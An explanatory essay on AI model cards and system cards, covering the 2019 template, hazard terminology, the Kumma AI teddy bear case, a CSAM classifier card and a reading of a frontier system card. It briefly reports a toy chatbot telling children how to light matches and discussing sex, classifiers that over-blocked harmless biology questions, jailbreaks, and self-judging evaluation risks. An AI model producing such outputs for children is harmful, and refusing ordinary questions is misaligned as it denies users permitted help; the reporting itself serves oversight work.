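# Model cards and system cards: what they disclose and how hazard information can be added

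## What model cards and system cards are, and what counts as a hazard

Model cards and system cards are documents in which the maker of an artificial intelligence (AI) model or product states what it is for, how it performed in tests and what can go wrong with it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a one- to two-page record to accompany a trained model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now publish far longer documents with their major releases. Most cards describe the model as it was at release. Users and outside testers keep finding faults afterward, and several groups have proposed ways to record those hazards in the card or alongside it.

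### Models and systems

A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, is a very large file of numbers with some code to run it. Training adjusts the numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model produces useful text. In *Building Trust*, a paper from the software company Red Hat, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) point out that a model is therefore mostly data, whereas ordinary software is mostly code.

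People rarely use a model on its own. A chatbot, for example, is an AI system that has a model as one of its parts. When a user types a question, the chatbot's code may first search the web or a store of company documents for relevant passages, then pass the question and the passages to the model. Filters called guardrails check the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. Red Hat, in a post introducing its system cards, compares the bare model to an engine on a test bench and notes that one model can power hundreds of products.

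The same model can be safe in one product and harmful in another. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published its tests of four toys that contain AI chatbots. One was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. By default the bear ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that adults were also using in ChatGPT, and Futurism reported that some of the bear's worst replies came while it was running on that model. OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports that the bear explained how to find and light matches and, when researchers prompted it, talked in depth about sex. Instructions for lighting a match are harmless when ChatGPT gives them to an adult, but toymakers market AI toys for ages 3 to 12, and the same instructions are dangerous to a four-year-old. The toymakers had added their own guardrails, but *Trouble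 in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) found that these varied in effectiveness and sometimes failed entirely.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues give the example of a model that produces unsafe images in response to some prompts. This fault does no damage in an application that never uses the model to generate images.

Even the system may be too small a unit for assessing risk. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that risk arises from software, computing hardware and a company's governance practices together, and that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it to outsiders.

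### Who writes a card, and who reads it

The maker writes the card, but a product like Kumma has two makers who know different things. OpenAI trained GPT-4o and published a system card for it. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, recounts that OpenAI rated the model's risk, after safeguards, as low or medium for cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and autonomy. Those ratings do little to help a parent choose a teddy bear. FoloToy decided who would use the bear and which guardrails to put in it, so FoloToy would have had to write the bear's card.

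That parent is the buyer, the reader Red Hat has in mind when it compares a system card to a product label that people read before paying. FoloToy is a downstream developer, meaning it built its product on another company's model. It needed to know what OpenAI intended the model for and which protections it would have to add itself. Murray and colleagues note that OpenAI does not currently recommend its own chatbot for children. A card's statement of intended use should include facts like this, though a downstream developer can still ignore them. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, reported on a later PIRG study suggesting that leading AI companies do little to police how paying developers use their models.

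Regulators read cards to learn how a system might fail in ways that affect people. Outside researchers, such as PIRG's testers, want enough detail about the maker's tests to compare those tests with their own. Mitchell and colleagues also intended cards for the people a system affects, here the child and the family, who might use a card to understand what happened to them and seek a remedy.

One document can't easily serve all of these readers, because a parent wants a page in plain words and a researcher wants methods and numbers. Meta, which has written system cards for the general public, warned in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) that adding or deleting a single word can make a simplified technical explanation wrong.

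A company that writes its own card is reporting on itself, which raises a question of trust. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not fully solve this, because some safety details are legitimately confidential and others take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors with access to non-public information. Developers already often cite third parties' tests in their cards, including tests that drew on non-public information.

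### Where the cards came from

The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet that describes how a component performs under different test conditions. Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed it for AI with "datasheets for datasets", which record a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and recommended uses. Gebru also co-wrote the model card paper, which extended the practice from data to trained models. It appeared as a preprint in 2018 and at a conference in January 2019. The paper set out nine parts for a card and put most weight on test results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type.

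In February 2022, Meta proposed a "System Card" in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022). The card would show a system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses different pieces of data, including protected information. Meta argued that a model card gives an incomplete picture when several models work together or when one model does different jobs. For example, Meta uses image classifiers both to flag harmful content and to choose posts that a user might like. An error in flagging could leave an abusive picture online, while an error in choosing posts could put a dull one in someone's feed.

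The pilot card covered the Instagram feed, where a system ranks unseen posts from the accounts a person follows by how likely they are to interest that person. Meta acknowledged three limits. Its systems change constantly, so a card goes out of date. It runs experiments on its users, so one card may not describe what every user sees. Too much detail could also help an attacker. By June 2023, Meta had published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2023).

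*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) uses the term "system card" differently, for a scorecard produced by a formal audit. It is meant for software that helps decide matters such as bail or credit. The audit has 56 criteria arranged in a four-by-four grid. The rows are data, model, code and the whole system, and the columns are development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. A reviewer or a computer grades each criterion, either as pass or fail or on a scale from poor to excellent. The card shows four concentric circles, one for each column, with each criterion drawn as an arc coloured from red (worst) to green (best).

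Some of the criteria are strict. For example, a system fails on human oversight if no human can overrule its decisions, whatever the system's purpose. But Gursoy and Kakadiaris left the detailed grading standards to future work, and until those exist, two auditors could colour the same arc differently.

The laboratories' cards derive from all of this but follow none of it closely. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 described the model's limitations and the work of more than fifty outside experts who had tried to make it misbehave, and included a warning that the examples were selective and many of the evaluations incomplete. Anthropic also uses the name "system card", but Google DeepMind often publishes similar material as a "model card", so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. Samadi distinguishes the two by purpose, with a model card explaining how to understand and use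 a model and a system card explaining how a company assessed, restricted and released a system.

### Hazard, flaw, vulnerability, incident and risk

People who write about what can go wrong with AI use five words whose everyday meanings overlap. The Kumma case can illustrate all five, with hypothetical examples where the tests found none.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of Kumma |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Something about a model or system that could cause harm | The bear will explain to a small child how to find and light matches |
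| Flaw | Unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the maker defined | A children's toy holds a long conversation about sex |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system | Hypothetical: a gap that lets a stranger download recordings of a child's voice |
| Incident | An event in which harm actually occurs | Hypothetical: a child follows the bear's instructions and suffers a burn |
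| Risk | How likely a harm is, taken together with how bad it would be | The chance that a child asks about matches and acts on the answer, weighed with the injuries that could follow |

The literature separates these terms less clearly than the table does. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common way to report AI faults, makes "flaw" the broadest category, covering anything that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference is that safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability".

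Definitions of "incident" also differ. Longpre and colleagues include policy violations, so Kumma counts as an incident under their definition because OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) limits the word to actual harm and calls potential danger a hazard. The OECD's list of harms includes injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment, but not breaches of a company's policy. PIRG's evidence came from its own testers talking to the toys, so Kumma looks more like a hazard under the OECD's definition. However, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's public monitor, *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), describes Kumma as having given dangerous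 instructions to children.

Whether a flaw is called a hazard, a vulnerability or an incident can affect who will accept a report of it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that Anthropic and Google had forms for vulnerabilities, while OpenAI had separate forms for vulnerabilities and safety incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepted reports of hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know which channels existed or which one applied to a given flaw.

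"Hazard" has two senses in the literature on cards. In the broad sense, it means any source of possible harm, including a dangerous ability that works as designed. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-5's "thinking" version as highly capable in biology and chemistry and activated extra safeguards for that reason. The model had not malfunctioned, but knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher can also help someone who wants to make a weapon. The large laboratories' system cards deal mostly with hazards of this sort.

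Red Hat's proposals use "hazard" more narrowly. Sidhpurwala and colleagues define a safety hazard as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the model's design. Intent is the maker's statement of what the model or system is for and how well it should perform. Scope is the statement of its limits, including known problems the maker will not or cannot fix. GPT-5's skill in biology is not a hazard under this definition, because OpenAI expected it.

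An advantage of the narrow definition is that two people who disagree about a behaviour can compare it with a written statement of what the product is for. But the result depends heavily on what the developer wrote. Kumma's talk about sex would plainly be a hazard if FoloToy had declared that the bear was for conversation suitable for young children, but if FoloToy had declared nothing, a tester would have no statement to compare the bear's behaviour with.

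A written scope of what counts as a hazard can also become outdated. Sidhpurwala and colleagues observe that a security vulnerability exists from the moment it enters the software or model, even before anyone finds it, whereas people may come to see an output as harmful only years later, or in one culture and not another.

### How software security does it

The hazard proposals are partly based on a system that software companies have used for decades to record weaknesses. Three parts of that system are relevant here.

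CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public system for numbering software weaknesses. When someone reports a weakness, an organisation authorised to issue numbers, often the software's own maker, gives it a unique one. The maker, researchers, customers and automated scanners that look for known problems then all use that number. The entry often includes a severity score, so a company can decide what to fix first without studying each weakness in detail. The maker can contest a number, and the programme can withdraw it.

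A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components inside a product. It matters because most software contains other people's software. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe weakness (CVE-2021-44228) in Log4j, a free component that keeps activity logs in many programs. Companies then had to find out which of their products contained Log4j, and those with a bill of materials could search it instead of examining the products themselves.

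A product with a faulty component can still be safe, because it may never run the faulty part of the code. Software makers can use a standard format called VEX, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, to state whether a particular product is affected by a numbered vulnerability, not affected, fixed or still under investigation. A scanner can read the statement and drop a false alarm. The image model that never generates images presents the same problem.

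Sidhpurwala and colleagues think CVE numbers and VEX statements can also serve for security vulnerabilities in AI models. Safety hazards such as Kumma's are harder to record this way. Even the toy's components can vary, since FoloToy let customers choose through a web portal which model powered the bear. When the toy returned to sale later in November 2025, Futurism found two versions of the newer GPT-5.1 among the options. FoloToy cites a follow-up test in which PIRG called the product "better behaved" after safety updates, but a change of model could account for some of that improvement. Another toymaker using GPT-4o would want to know which version had the problem, what fixed it, and whether its own product was affected. Red Hat's 2024 paper and its successor, *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), propose numbered hazards and a record of fixes to answer these questions.

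## The original model card, from a smile detector in 2019 to a child-safety classifier in 2026

Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card for a narrower problem, so numbered hazards and records of fixes would be additions to it. In the 2010s, companies were selling classifiers, models that sort inputs such as photos or comments into categories. Some worked much worse for some groups of people than for others. If a classifier came with documentation, it contained very little about how well the classifier performed or for whom.

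Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that commercial systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The companies could have run such tests before selling their products, but the errors were discovered only after people had used the systems and reported bad experiences.

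An overall accuracy figure can hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose a company tests a face detector on 1,000 people, 50 of whom are darker-skinned women. The detector misses 20 of those women and 10 of the other 950 people. The company can truthfully advertise 97% accuracy, although the detector misses 40% of the darker-skinned women.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for each group, a practice called disaggregated evaluation. They pointed out that other industries had been late to adopt it. Crash testers had no dummies with a typical female build until studies of real side collisions showed that women suffered serious head injuries more often than men. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration has required drug companies to break down trial results by age, race and gender only since 1998.

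"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also calls for results for combinations of groups, citing a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused the company of refusing to hire Black women. The judges reasoned that General Motors hired plenty of women and plenty of Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in the factories. A card with one figure for women and another for Black people could similarly miss a model's failures for Black women.

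### The nine parts and the smile detector

Mitchell and colleagues divided the model card into nine sections and filled in two example cards, one for a model that detects whether the person in a photo is smiling.

| Part of the card | What the developer should state | What the smile-detector card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model, when, which version and type it is, its licence, and where to send questions | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a neural network of a kind common in image analysis |
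| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope | Adding cartoon smiles to photos, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for judging emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance, and which of these the developer tested | Possible factors include gender, age, race, skin type, camera and lighting; tested for gender and age |
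| Metrics | The measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, and how uncertain they are | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, why the developer chose them, and how it prepared them | The test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same details as for the evaluation data, as far as the developer can share them | The training portion of CelebA |
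| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Charts of the error rates by gender and age |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on people's lives, risks and harms, and steps taken to reduce them | The photos show public figures, and the project inferred no new information about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as untested groups | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories |

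The out-of-scope list under intended use borrows from warning labels on food and toys, and is meant to prevent mistakes a reader is likely to make. Someone might well buy a smile detector to measure whether customers are happy. This card warns that the people who labelled the training photos judged only how faces looked, not what anyone felt.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that evaluation data include hard cases as well as typical ones. For example, a company building a model for a workplace where everyone is of a similar age and background should also test it on children, elderly people and others who might walk in. Mitchell and colleagues ask for less detail about training data, which a company may regard as a trade secret, and accept basic facts about how it is distributed among groups.

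The third row of the table lists skin type among the factors that could matter, but CelebA had no labels for it, so the researchers could not test for the failure that Buolamwini had found. The card at least discloses this. Without a section for untested factors, a buyer would have been left to assume that the detector worked equally well on everyone.

### Four ways to count mistakes

A smile detector gives each photo a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the photo is labelled "smiling". The detector can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a person labelled as smiling who isn't, and a false negative is a smiling person labelled as not smiling. The developer can calculate two different rates for each kind, depending on what they divide the number of mistakes by.

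In a hypothetical test on 1,000 photos, half show a person smiling. The detector correctly detects 450 of the 500 smiles and misses 50. It also wrongly detects a smile in 40 of the other 500 photos.

| Rate | The question it answers | In the imagined test |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Of the people who are not smiling, how many does the detector label as smiling? | 40 of 500, or 8% |
| False negative rate | Of the people who are smiling, how many does it label as not smiling? | 50 of 500, or 10% |
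| False discovery rate | Of the people it labels as smiling, how many are not? | 40 of 490, or about 8% |
| False omission rate | Of the people it labels as not smiling, how many are? | 50 of 510, or about 10% |

In the real card, all four rates fell between 4% and 14% at the chosen threshold. But the false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" labels that were wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups.

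Mitchell and colleagues suggest training the detector further on photos of older men. That would help if the detector misreads older men's faces, but the false discovery rate can also be high because few of the men are smiling. Suppose only 300 of 1,000 older men are smiling, and the detector performs exactly as well on them as in the imagined test above. It correctly labels 270 men as smiling and wrongly labels 56 of the other 700 as smiling, so 17% of its 326 "smiling" labels are wrong. That is double the rate in the earlier test, but the false positive rate is still 8%, which shows that the detector itself is no worse.

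This is a good reason to follow the paper's advice and publish all four rates. Another is that different people care about different rates. In a surveillance system, the operators want few false negatives, to avoid missing anyone, while the people under surveillance want few false positives. Moving the threshold usually lowers one rate and raises the other, so Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to explain which error they prioritized and why. For online cards, they suggest a slider that lets readers see the results at other thresholds.

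The smile detector also missed more smiles on men overall than on women. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" concludes that the detector would suit an app that picks out "fun moments" from a photo album, where it matters more to find smiles than to be sure that someone isn't smiling. The paper warns against using it on a diverse range of people.

### A card for each version

The second example covers TOXICITY, a classifier that scores online comments by how likely people are to find them rude or disrespectful enough to leave a discussion. Jigsaw, a Google unit, developed it in 2017 to support human moderators and offered it to other companies through its Perspective API. The card gives results for the first and fifth versions.

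The test used template sentences that differed only in the word for a group of people, so a fair classifier should do equally well whichever word appears. The measure was "pinned AUC", which doesn't require a threshold. It is roughly the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one when comments about one group are mixed with comments about all the others.

Version 1 did badly on comments containing any of several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Some users had already noticed this. Jigsaw changed the model, and version 5 treated the terms much more equally. Mitchell and colleagues use the contrast to argue that developers should update the card with every release, because a moderator who read the version 1 results while running version 5 would look for a problem that had largely disappeared. They also suggest that a team required to produce such a card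 at launch might find the bias before its users did.

That last claim is plausible, but the example can't prove it, because the card came after the fix. The card also warns that the test's artificial sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments, so a good score for version 5 doesn't guarantee equal treatment in messier online comments.

### Where hazards went in the original card

The 2019 card already had a place for hazards in its section on ethical considerations. Under "risks and harms", developers describe what could go wrong when people use the model. They should try to identify who would be harmed, how likely the harm is and how large it would be. If they can't work this out, they should write that they considered the question but don't know the answer. The section also covers what they did to reduce risks and any known uses that are especially fraught.

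Neither worked example answers the prompt. The smile-detector card mentions only that the photos show celebrities. The toxicity card lists five values that guide Perspective API, such as inclusivity and privacy, and explains that the model ignores a user's history for privacy reasons. An answer could easily have explained that if a classifier scores harmless comments containing the word "gay" as toxic, moderators may remove them, and gay people would bear most of the harm. The section omits this, so readers have to piece it together from the charts of test results, which also give some idea of how likely it was.

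The prompt also has no procedure for adding a hazard that a user reports after release, or for recording that a fix has worked. The card does include a contact address, and its version number lets users match known bugs to the right model.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged a larger weakness, that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. They thought standardisation was unlikely, at least in the near term, to prevent misleading cards, whether or not the developer meant to mislead. They recommended combining cards with outside audits, tests designed to make the model fail, and better ways for users to give feedback. They also assumed that a developer would publish a card only after a careful review had found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks, and they did not intend the card to replace that review.

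### A classifier for child sexual abuse images

Online platforms search for child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, in two ways. Hash matching compares an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of images investigators have already identified, so it can't find new material. Classifiers estimate whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse. Platforms, police and charities rely on them to filter uploads, identify victims and decide which cases to examine first.

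Until recently, the companies that make these classifiers published almost nothing about how well they work. According to Mitchell and four co-writers in *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (Tech Policy Press), a safety engineer choosing a tool typically could not find out how many AI-generated abuse images it misses, whether skin tone and gender affect the result, or whether it works on video as well as on still images. An engineer who doesn't know these things may set the threshold badly or assign too few human reviewers.

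OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its CSAM Image Classifier on 16 November 2026. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), it was the first model card for any classifier of this kind. ROOST makes free online-safety software, including Coop, which organisations use to review flagged images. Coop displays a model card for every outside classifier connected to it, and shows empty fields if the maker has supplied nothing.

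Most of the headings in OpenAI's card would fit the 2019 template: architecture, data, training, evaluation, intended uses and known limitations. The card has no section called ethical considerations. It adds sections on how OpenAI chose which version to launch and how to use the classifier within a wider child-safety system, which a one-page card would not have had room for.

OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. Working with NCMEC gave OpenAI access to restricted data from past cases. OpenAI tested the classifier offline, on images it had held back from training, and online, on the kind of images users upload. It reported results separately for photographs and AI-generated images, and by age, race and sex. The classifier performed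 worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and OpenAI had not yet tested it on video.

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images uploaded by users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), it estimated that switching to the new one would cut the number of flags by 48% and still catch about as much abuse as before. Each flag would then be almost twice as likely to be correct, and reviewers, who have to look at every flagged image, would have about half as many to check. The comparison doesn't measure how much abuse both tools miss.

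### Why the share of correct alarms depends on rarity

Precision is the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of abusive images that it catches. They restate the smile detector's error rates: precision is 100% minus the false discovery rate, and recall is 100% minus the false negative rate. OpenAI's card has a section on precision because precision on a test set can be very different from precision on a platform's own traffic.

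The effect was small for the older men in the smile example, but it can be enormous for abuse images, because they are a tiny fraction of uploads on most platforms. Suppose a hypothetical classifier scans 10 million images, catching 85% of the abusive ones and wrongly flagging one in every 1,000 harmless ones.

| Share of images that are abusive | Abusive images caught | Harmless images flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
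|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test set) | 4,250,000 | 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 85,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,500 | 9,990 | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 850 | 9,999 | 8% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. A platform that saw only the 99.9% figure might ban users automatically. If one in 10,000 images on its service were abusive, more than nine in ten of the classifier's alarms would be false. An engineer who knows the recall and false positive rate can work out the precision for any platform whose share of abusive images is roughly known.

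Early testers of the classifier reported results that measure different things. The company fal, which hosts image-generating models, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These two figures can't be compared directly because the companies have different users, fal counted only the flags with the highest scores, and a company may have reasons not to ban someone even when a flag is correct. A third tester, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This figure measures recall and doesn't show how many harmless drawings the classifier flagged.

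Organisations that want free access must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. This condition is sensible because many alarms can be false. It also makes the card's figures important for staffing, since a platform has to estimate how many images its reviewers will see, and viewing a lot of this material can damage their mental health.

### Which children the classifier misses

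The most troubling result in the card comes from disaggregated evaluation. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed nearly 39% of the Black-tagged images and 10% to 16% of the rest. If the test images resemble those in circulation, abuse of Black children is at least twice as likely to escape detection as abuse of children from the other groups.

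An average over all the images would have hidden this finding, just as an average hid the failures Buolamwini found. The finding also comes closer to answering the old prompt on risks and harms than either 2019 example did, because it identifies who is harmed and gives the classifier's failure rate for them.

Mitchell wrote the assessment with Alexandra Rodriguez, J. Nathan Matias, Camille François and Juliet Shen. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and argue that it should now investigate the causes and show an improvement. Their praise is not entirely disinterested, since François works at ROOST, which connected the classifier to its own software for the launch. But they draw attention to the card's worst number, and their argument for disclosure doesn't depend on the classifier being good.

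Companies fear that publishing such numbers will attract criticism or legal liability. Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the risk to children exists whether or not anyone discloses it, and that hiding it only stops others from measuring progress. They add that greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition. The fear is still reasonable for a company. OpenAI now has a published racial gap, and buyers can't tell whether its competitors' gaps are larger because those companies haven't published theirs.

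Rodriguez and colleagues still find several shortcomings, many of which one company can't fix alone. The field has no agreed standards for measuring these tools. The card uses American racial categories, which are a poor guide to what people look like and so to what an image model might get wrong. Performance across age groups also needs to improve. Some of these problems may come from the third-party data OpenAI depends on, and classifiers trained on other collections, such as Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, may have quite different weaknesses.

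The caveat about integrity is especially important here because possessing these images is a crime in most countries, so an outside researcher can't simply assemble a test set and check OpenAI's figures. In the card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarking, and ROOST has begun research into the accuracy of detection tools. Until independent tests exist, readers mostly have to trust the company. A card for the next version, with the same breakdown by race, would at least show whether OpenAI had narrowed the gap, much as the toxicity card did for Jigsaw.

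### One task and many

The model card works well for these classifiers because each one makes a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether an image shows abuse. Experts can usually establish the correct answer, and the four error rates then cover every way the classifier can be wrong. A developer can list the intended uses in a few lines and choose test images that resemble them.

A general-purpose model has no such list. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI tested it separately for unsafe answers, factual errors, stereotypes, leaks of private data and unauthorized purchases, among other things, and nearly every test had its own measure. OpenAI used the same measure in two tests of requests for sexual content involving minors, and the agent's responses were safe 100% of the time in the standard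 test and 85.4% of the time in a harder one built from longer conversations. How often it responds safely in ordinary use depends on what people ask, so neither figure gives that rate.

The four error rates also don't measure dangerous abilities that work as designed. OpenAI treated both the agent and GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Any help the agent gave someone trying to make a weapon would count as a correct answer.

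## A frontier system card read section by section, Claude Opus 5.5

For dangerous abilities that work as designed, developers rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. The system card reports which thresholds a model has reached and why. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, does this for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research. It also covers hacking, harmful conversations and the model's own misbehaviour.

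Claude is Anthropic's family of language models. The card compares Opus 5.5 mainly with its predecessor, Opus 5, and with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released three weeks earlier. The last two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 has looser limits on biology and hacking and is available only to vetted customers.

The 2019 model card was meant to be a page or two long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages, and its table of contents shows roughly how Anthropic divides the space. The Opus 5.5 card opens with the same subjects in the same order.

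| Part of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | Approximate pages | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | 31 | Weapons, AI research and the overall risk of misbehaviour |
| Cyber | 14 | Hacking ability and the safeguards around it |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of a model that acts on a computer, and attacks on it |
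| Alignment | 49 | Whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends |
| Model welfare | 27 | Whether the model shows signs of distress or has preferences |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, science, office work and other tasks |

### Why Anthropic chose CB-1 and not CB-2

The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could do the work of the rare experts whose skill is the main limit on developing new weapons.

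Anthropic runs automated tests on its most capable models and also tests them with human experts and participants. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model and then judge how good the help was.

The CB-1 decision was a precaution. Anthropic (2026) writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold, in the Fable 5.1 entry on its Transparency Hub, a web page that summarises each card. It had treated earlier models as if they passed, and it put Opus 5.5 in the same category because Opus 5.5 was broadly as capable as those models.

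For CB-2, Anthropic asked whether Opus 5.5 had overcome the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The two models performed similarly across the evaluations, and the experts found three weaknesses that remained:

- The model struggled to come up with genuinely new ideas.
- It sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on the abstracts of papers.
- It made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice.

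Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for scarce human experts. Someone who can't spot the model's errors would still need an expert to check its work.

The third weakness matters much less if the user is an expert, so the wording of the threshold is important. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary by the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, CB-2 used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Version 3.3 of the policy, in effect since 26 May 2026, instead requires that a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a new weapon. A team with its own experts might catch the model's errors and still benefit from its help, so under the old wording the third weakness would have been a poorer reason for placing the model below CB-2. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic regards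 the change as a clarification. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among recent changes to the policy.

Opus 5.5 has more extensive safeguards than the CB-1 label alone would suggest. Anthropic runs classifiers that check conversations in real time and block help with known weapons. It also gave the model the expanded biology safeguards it had built for Fable 5, which restrict help with research that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

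*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes how classifiers divert flagged requests from Fable 5 to a less capable model, Opus 5. At launch, the classifiers diverted almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted content and reported about 85% fewer diversions. Fable 5 should now usually answer a question about a blood test, while sensitive work in virology and toxicology remains restricted.

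Anthropic later released a cheaper model, Sonnet 5.5, which it also treats as CB-1 but gives narrower biology safeguards. A downstream developer who read only the CB-1 label would not know which biology questions each model will answer.

### Whether the model could speed up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research applies to a model that could do the work of the company's research staff or dramatically speed it up. The worry is that AI could then improve faster than people can check it.

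Anthropic gives two main reasons for placing Opus 5.5 below the threshold. The first is that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The second is that Anthropic had not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI. With such a doubling, for example, each year's worth of progress at the earlier pace would take six months.

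The second measure is hard for an outsider to check. Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, and buying more computing power and hiring more people also speed up its work.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside organisations that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own conclusion.

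METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 over ten business days and gave it five tasks. One was a restricted version of a popular contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

METR calls its evaluation preliminary. It did not try to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The outside evaluation therefore adds some support to Anthropic's conclusion but does not confirm that the model is below the threshold.

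### Hacking ability

Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every hacking test in the card. Anthropic saw no indication that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. But an attacker can do a lot of damage with known methods, so the model still needed safeguards.

ExploitGym, one of the tests Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1, measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack that reads a secret password. Models sometimes get in through a different flaw, so an AI judge checks which flaw each attack used. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 itself as the judge, so if the model tends to misread its own attacks, the count of successes will be wrong.

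For Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept Opus 5's rules on which kinds of hacking help to block, but temporarily made the classifiers more cautious to leave a wider margin against jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). It had found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category.

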